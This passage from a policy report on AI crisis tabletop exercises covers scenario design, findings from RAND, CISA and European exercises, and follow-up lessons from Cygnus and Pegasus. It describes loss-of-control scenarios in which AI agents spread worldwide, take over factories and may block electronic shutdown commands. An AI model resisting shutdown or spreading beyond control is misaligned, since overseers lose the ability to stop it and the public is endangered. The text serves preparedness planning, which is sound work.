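Guidance from the Scottish Government's Scottish Cyber Coordination Centre suggests a tabletop once a year for senior leaders and every three to six months for operational teams. For AI exercises, it would also make sense to repeat the tabletop whenever critical services adopt a very different model or the government gains a new legal power. The next exercise should test the same decision with a different story, such as an agent that misdirects food deliveries, because players may remember the answer from last time.

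Later exercises can also be held without notice, which is a useful way to evaluate whether responders can mobilise, according to Ready Scotland's *Exercise activity*. An unannounced exercise would be a poor way to start, because a team that has never discussed the plan would mostly learn that it was unprepared.

### Common faults and how to spot them

**The scenario gives the answer away.** Players agree on a cause within minutes, and nobody suggests another. This can happen if the first slide mentions a "rogue AI", because players then know they don't need to look for an intruder. Smith and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the attacker unknown until the second turn. Organisers can test a draft on two colleagues who haven't seen it. If both immediately choose the same option for the same reason, the scenario is too easy.

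**The decision-makers are absent.** Players keep saying "we would escalate that", and observers keep noting the names of people who aren't in the room. A deputy can stand in if she would have the same authority in a real emergency. But making a leader unavailable on purpose can be valuable. In the Cabinet Office's sample exercise, senior managers are missing so that staff have to find out what they can decide without them. Heron's facilitator could send the minister out of the room during inject 2 to see whether the duty director declares an emergency.

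**The players act as if the company and the state have no conflict of interest.** Larkfield answers every question at once, nobody calls a lawyer, and the minister never worries about having praised the company. The private briefs are meant to prevent this, but a player from the real developer may still behave unusually well in front of officials. One remedy is to have Larkfield's players and the government's players swap roles for one inject, so that an official has to argue against the shutdown and an executive has to demand it.

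**Nothing changes afterwards.** The clearest sign is the same finding appearing in two reports in a row. Another is a recommendation with no owner or deadline, such as "improve communication". The Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Digest* quotes an inquiry report calling for "change implemented as a result" when an exercise goes wrong. NCSC advises organisations to carry out the recommendations before their next exercise. If Larkfield still can't say who its critical customers are, another half-day exercise will only repeat that finding.

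## What AI crisis exercises have found and whether they improve readiness

Governments, research institutes and companies have held AI crisis exercises in recent years. Most of those with published reports lasted a few hours. The reports describe several of the same gaps in official planning but contain little evidence about whether taking part would help the players do better in a real emergency.

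### A model that the state had paid for

Shamir and colleagues reported in July 2026 on exercises that RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the first turn, before an open-weight rival appeared, criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so a minister who acted against the company would be admitting a government failure and damaging a national asset.

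The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and purchasing contracts to obtain more information.

Other gaps had less to do with the developer. National agencies had never assessed how exposed their critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so players couldn't tell which systems to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help, and players debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or with possible adversaries too. Players found that giving specific instructions to the most exposed organisations was more useful than issuing broad public warnings or staying silent. In the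 Porter case, this would mean telling the hospitals that use Porter for server management to revoke its access, before issuing any general statement about AI.

### An attack with no known attacker

RAND held four sessions of its American exercise on loss of control over two months, starting in spring 2025. The scenario began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. By the second turn, uncontrolled AI agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew what the agents were trying to do.

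Smith and colleagues report that the players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI agent acting alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

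This is compatible with the advice to escalate an incident without waiting to learn its cause. The players also listed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. In the Porter case, officials can move insulin between hospitals and disconnect the copies before they know the cause, but they should wait for better evidence before they accuse another country.

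All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do so selectively. Officials would have needed to know which machines were in use, who made them and how to reach the manufacturers, some of which were abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an agent that controls a machine's software might block an electronic command. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised telephone and internet networks, so officials would need another way to talk to each other.

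Two groups discussed what to ask of the public but couldn't agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen, Del Castello and colleagues, 2026) describes a later RAND series of ten exercises on biology, with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

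A smaller simulation in Washington in April 2025 began with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. Players represented American agencies and foreign governments, including China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes a participant, Peter Huang, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered them all. But an emergency plan doesn't have to cover every contingency, because some preparations, such as having a phone number that reaches the right engineer, are useful in most of them.

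### Exercises that include companies

The American cyber agency, CISA, held two exercises in 2024, and both included companies, unlike RAND's European and loss-of-control exercises. The first was in June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 AI experts, including staff from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, the FBI and the National Security Agency. Foreign officials also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

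CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises. In the first, players worked through how their organisations would share information and respond together to a cybersecurity incident in a system that used AI. The second added companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure and tested a draft of the agency's collaboration playbook.

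Few other AI exercises have followed this sensible sequence of discussing a problem, writing a draft and then testing the draft. But outside readers of the playbook can't easily tell which parts the exercises changed. CISA's announcement of the first exercise quotes ten company executives, who all praise the event or the cooperation behind it. They spoke within a day of the exercise, before anyone could have acted on its lessons.

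Companies also hold their own exercises. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 9 October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for the political and public backlash after a catastrophic AI event. They expected the event to be a large cyberattack, which might cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

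The planners assumed that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut down AI. They also expected obstacles, including lawmakers' limited knowledge of AI, the economy's dependence on AI investment, and the many open-weight models already in circulation. According to Curi, the preparation is mainly an effort to educate members of Congress. OpenAI told her that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

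Companies can reasonably rehearse their response to a backlash, but this doesn't prepare anyone to contain the harm. If Larkfield's executives had spent a day practising for a parliamentary hearing, its incident commander still wouldn't know how long ambulance dispatchers need to switch to working manually. Officials who hear that a developer "runs crisis exercises" should ask which decisions its staff practised.

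### Which findings apply to unintended harm

Several of the scenarios involve misuse, so their lessons only partly apply to accidents.

| Exercise | Cause of the harm | Useful for an accident | Less useful for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals misuse a model | Crisis threshold, independent assessment, conflict of interest over a state-backed company | Keeping the model away from criminals |
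| RAND, loss of control | AI agents with no known controller | Selective shutdown, manual backups, contacts at companies | Deterring hostile states |
| RAND, biology | An accidental release, along with a race for weapons | Early warning and surveillance | Tracking groups that want weapons |
| CISA | A security incident in an AI system | Contacts and rules for sharing information | Finding and expelling an intruder |
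| Company rehearsals | A rogue agent or a malicious user | Planning for public anger | Lobbying over new laws |

None of these exercises centres on a case like Porter's, in which a faulty update to a widely used product harms people, and the developer, a cloud provider and the government must decide together what to switch off. This is a large gap because such an accident could happen without an attacker or very advanced AI.

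The need for an agreed threshold for escalation is well supported. The lack of one delayed the European officials, and players in RAND's biology series also disagreed about when to escalate. A threshold is needed for accidents at least as much as for attacks, because an accident may begin with ordinary customer complaints.

Governments' dependence on companies is another recurring finding. The European officials relied on the developer, and the American players thought the government would need information from network owners and probably help from AI companies' specialists. In an accident, the developer may be more willing to help than a criminal would be, but it still has a reason to play down its mistake.

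Huang's remark suggests that nobody had settled who would do what. The exercises provide limited evidence about unclear leadership and may have underestimated the problem. In RAND's American sessions, the facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired the meeting, so players never had to work out who should call it. An exercise that starts with a phone call to a junior duty officer would better test whether people know who should lead.

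### How much these exercises can prove

Exercises are useful for revealing gaps. If 15 senior officials can't say when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, their government probably has no threshold that works in practice, and one exercise is enough to show that. Exercises are much less useful for finding out how common a problem is or which solution would work.

One reason is who takes part. Only 17 of the 50 players in the four sessions on loss of control were current or former government officials, and 11 of those attended the same session. Most of the others were analysts from RAND and similar organisations. RAND deliberately invited people who knew about AI policy or had an interest in it, so an ordinary group of ministers might have been slower to suspect an AI agent.

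The number of groups is also small. If all four groups raised the same problem, it could still be one that only 47% of all possible groups would raise. Even if RAND had picked the four at random, there would be about a 5% chance (0.47⁴) of them all raising such a problem. With three groups, as in Europe, the 47% falls to 37%. Repeating the exercise with similar people wouldn't help much, because they would probably share the same blind spots.

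An exercise's findings can also come from its script. Smith and colleagues hid the attacker's identity in the first turn, and players then said they needed to know who had attacked. The European organisers gave players no reliable way to assess FlowGPT, and players then said they needed one. These exercises are weak evidence for either need because the organisers built the problems into the scenarios, though both needs are probably real, since governments have trouble identifying attackers and testing models. Conclusions the script didn't force, such as the European officials' preference for specific instructions over broad warnings, are more informative.

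Organisers may also favour particular conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute helped develop the European exercises, and one conclusion was that governments need independent technical capacity to evaluate AI, which the institute provides. RAND paid for its loss-of-control series partly with gifts from donors who also fund work on AI risk, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, though it says that donors have no influence over its findings. RAND's own analysts also reported the players' remarks to the public and chose which issues counted as key. The conclusions may still be right, but an exercise run by a sceptic of AI risk would be a useful check.

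Organisers differ in how much they claim. The Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary, but it urges governments to act immediately. Girven, of RAND, describes the organisation's sessions as a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about advanced AI. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that a RAND centre has run hundreds of simulations, and that they "advance readiness". Hundreds of sessions could teach RAND a lot about how people discuss a crisis, but to show that readiness had improved, it would have to compare participants with similar people who hadn't taken part.

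Smith and colleagues plan a modest version of such a comparison. In future runs, some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. If these players make better decisions than earlier groups, that would suggest which investment is worth more. For this comparison, the organisers should keep everything else the same. In the first four runs, they slightly changed the scenario and the options between sessions.

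### Whether practice improves performance in a real emergency

No published study compares how exercised and unexercised teams handle a real AI emergency, so the best evidence comes from other fields. In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises and found that participants usually gained knowledge and confidence, but few studies followed them into a real emergency. Confidence is a poor measure of performance, because a participant who leaves with a false belief about who can stop a server may still feel well prepared.

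Some real emergencies suggest that exercises help. Boston's hospitals and emergency services had practised for mass casualties before two bombs exploded at the city's marathon in 2013, and everyone who reached hospital alive survived. Practice probably helped, but medical teams were already at the finish line and several major trauma hospitals were close by, so nobody can tell how much the exercises contributed.

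In May 2016, a large counter-terrorism exercise in Manchester overwhelmed the police officer responsible for running the first stage of the response and keeping the other emergency services informed. The police still hadn't corrected this weakness when a bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena a year later. The officer in that post again had too much to do, and fire crews took more than two hours to reach the scene.

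A fair test of whether exercises improve readiness would choose at random which teams take part in one. Hospitals suit such a test better than a cabinet because a government has hundreds of them. The health service could select some of the hospitals that use Porter, give a random half of them a tabletop exercise, and hold an unannounced drill at all the selected hospitals six months later. The drill would measure how long each pharmacy takes to return to manual ordering.

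Suppose this takes an average of 60 minutes without the exercise and 45 minutes with it, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. About 17 hospitals in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The hospitals without the exercise could do it afterwards, so any benefit to them would be delayed only briefly.

This test would show whether a common and fairly expensive type of training works, though not whether ministers make wiser decisions. A null result would also be useful, because the health service could spend the money on printed stock lists and spare insulin instead.

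### Cygnus and the lessons that Britain didn't carry out

Cygnus, a three-day pandemic exercise in October 2016, is Britain's best-known example of an exercise with too little follow-up. More than 950 people took part, from ministers to local emergency planners. In the scenario, a severe influenza pandemic had reached its seventh week, with up to half the population affected and as many as 400,000 extra deaths.

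The official report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and made 22 detailed recommendations. Local planners had warned, for instance, that social care couldn't support all the patients hospitals would need to discharge.

The British government set up a board in 2017 to prepare for pandemic influenza. It then moved staff to planning for a no-deal departure from the European Union, and the board didn't meet for a year from November 2018. The Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials had completed only eight of Cygnus's 22 recommendations by June 2020, when the pandemic's first wave had killed tens of thousands of people in Britain. The government didn't publish the Cygnus report until that October, after a newspaper obtained a leaked copy.

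Cygnus did have some effect. Officials drafted emergency legislation after the exercise, which gave the government a starting point for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Writing such a law from nothing in a few weeks would have been much harder. British ministers today have no draft order to a cloud provider, and preparing one in advance could help in the same way.

Carrying out all 22 recommendations would still have left a large gap. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, so players dealt with overflowing hospitals and mortuaries and had little reason to discuss how to stop the disease from spreading. Eight months earlier, a smaller exercise called Alice had covered a more relevant scenario, an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Alice raised the questions of quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment, but it received even less attention afterwards,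 and Britain was still short of plans for all three in 2020.

People who plan AI exercises could easily repeat this mistake. If an exercise begins when every hospital is already locked out, officials would learn to manage the consequences but not whether anybody could have stopped Porter on Thursday night.

### What Pegasus changed

In autumn 2025 the government held Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The scenario was a new enterovirus, from the group of viruses that includes polio. The exercise took place on three separate days between 18 September and 30 October, covering the virus's emergence, its containment and the effort to limit its effects. The government planned a further phase on recovery.

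This design corrected two faults of Cygnus. The disease wasn't influenza, so players couldn't rely on the old influenza plan. Because they started at the beginning of the outbreak, they also had to decide whether and how to contain it. Teams had time between the days to think about their earlier decisions.

These are changes in what officials practised. To find out whether Pegasus made the UK better prepared, someone has to track each of its lessons until the fix is shown to work. To make this easier, the Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It had also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevented it, and keep all these documents in one online archive.

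The same timetable would suit AI exercises, with two adjustments. Exercises should be less than three years apart, because AI agents change so much in a few months and because staff leave. If a fifth of the staff change jobs each year, only about half of those who took part in one exercise will still be there three years later (0.8³ ≈ 51%). A fault that could kill people tomorrow, such as a wrong emergency phone number, needs correcting the same day, without waiting for a published report.

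### How to check that a correction works

Organisations often count a correction as finished when somebody has written a document or attended a course. It would be better to close a correction only after it passes a test it could have failed, and someone other than the person who made the correction should judge that test. These are examples for the Porter case.

| Correction | Weak evidence | Better test | Who checks |
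|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider can find out who owns a server | The records are in a shared folder | At 3 a.m., the duty manager identifies the owners of 40 servers in ten minutes | AI Security Institute |
| Larkfield has a list of critical customers | The list exists | An official picks 20 hospitals that use Porter and looks for them on the list | Health department |
| Dispatchers can change to manual work in 15 minutes | Everyone has attended a course | Three different shifts make the change against the clock | An ambulance service from another region |
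| Ministers have a draft order for stopping servers | Lawyers have approved a template | Duty lawyers fill it in for an invented company within an hour | Cabinet Office |

The customer list shows why the test needs a random sample. If Larkfield chose the 20 hospitals, it would probably choose ones it knew were on the list. If the hospitals are chosen at random, a list that omits one hospital in ten has an 88% chance of failing.

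A central office should keep a register that marks each correction as not started, under way, in place but untested, or tested on a given date. The date matters because a correction can stop working when staff leave or a supplier changes its software. A phone number might need testing every month, and a legal template only when the law changes.

The register should also show which corrections matter most. An organisation could complete 20 of 22 corrections and still be unable to stop a server or reach the developer at night. Reporting only a percentage hides such gaps and gives managers a reason to finish the easy items first.

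Cygnus also shows the need for a rule about delays. The government had understandable reasons to move staff to Brexit planning, but nobody had to publicly accept the risk of leaving the pandemic work undone. If a department wants to postpone an important correction, its minister should have to sign a short statement giving the reason, a new deadline and the temporary protection in place until then. Ministers could still choose other priorities, but they would have to do so deliberately.

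Publishing the status of recommendations adds outside pressure to carry them out. In the United States, GAO, which audits for Congress, does this for each of its recommendations, including those that agencies have decided not to carry out. A British register could do the same but omit details that would help an attacker. For example, it could record that a provider had failed a shutdown test but not how.

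### How countries score on AI response and exercises

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) presents an international index that covers both incident response and exercises. Its authors led the work for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. The index assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information available on 31 August 2026. Countries receive a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D, but no overall score or ranking.

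The index describes tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Here is how many countries reached them on four indicators that matter in an emergency. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded shares.

| Indicator | Share in tier S or A | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of risk signals | About two thirds | 16 |
| Incident response, recovery and review | About 40% | 10 |
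| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter | 6 |
| Cross-border warnings, shared cases and joint exercises | Under 30% | 7 at most |

More countries appear ready to detect a danger than to respond to it, and fewer still are ready to warn other countries or hold exercises with them. This fits the complaints of the European and American players. But the tiers measure only whether arrangements exist, so a country can score well on response without being able to respond well.

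To reach tier A for incident response, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI. It also needs either an AI exercise or a real incident since 2024, plus one supporting element, such as rules for coordination between agencies. A two-hour tabletop exercise counts as much as a three-day national one, even if the participants fail every task.

Under Qiao and colleagues' criteria, a country can reach the top tier, S, only if it has handled an actual AI incident and has some record of review or improvement, but it doesn't need to have held an exercise. A country that had prevented every serious incident couldn't reach tier S, however often it practised. The rule makes some sense, since a real incident is a harder test than a simulation, but it means that a lower tier can reflect good luck or good prevention.

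For cross-border work, tier A requires a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and either joint safety guidance or an information-sharing agreement that covers AI. Tier S requires all three, which may partly explain why so few countries meet it.

Qiao and colleagues also warn that an arrangement may exist even if there is no public evidence of it. A government that exercises in secret may therefore get no credit, while one that publishes a plan it has never used does. The assessment also couldn't count the Australian government's response to the Medicare breach or the review that followed, because the government learned of the breach ten days after the cut-off date.

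The index is therefore most useful as a list of questions. An official whose country is in tier B for incident response can look up which condition is missing and ask who is working on it. A future edition could count how many of a country's corrections have passed a test, as well as checking that an exercise or review exists. Few governments publish that figure now, so most would start in a low tier and could move up only by making their corrections work.
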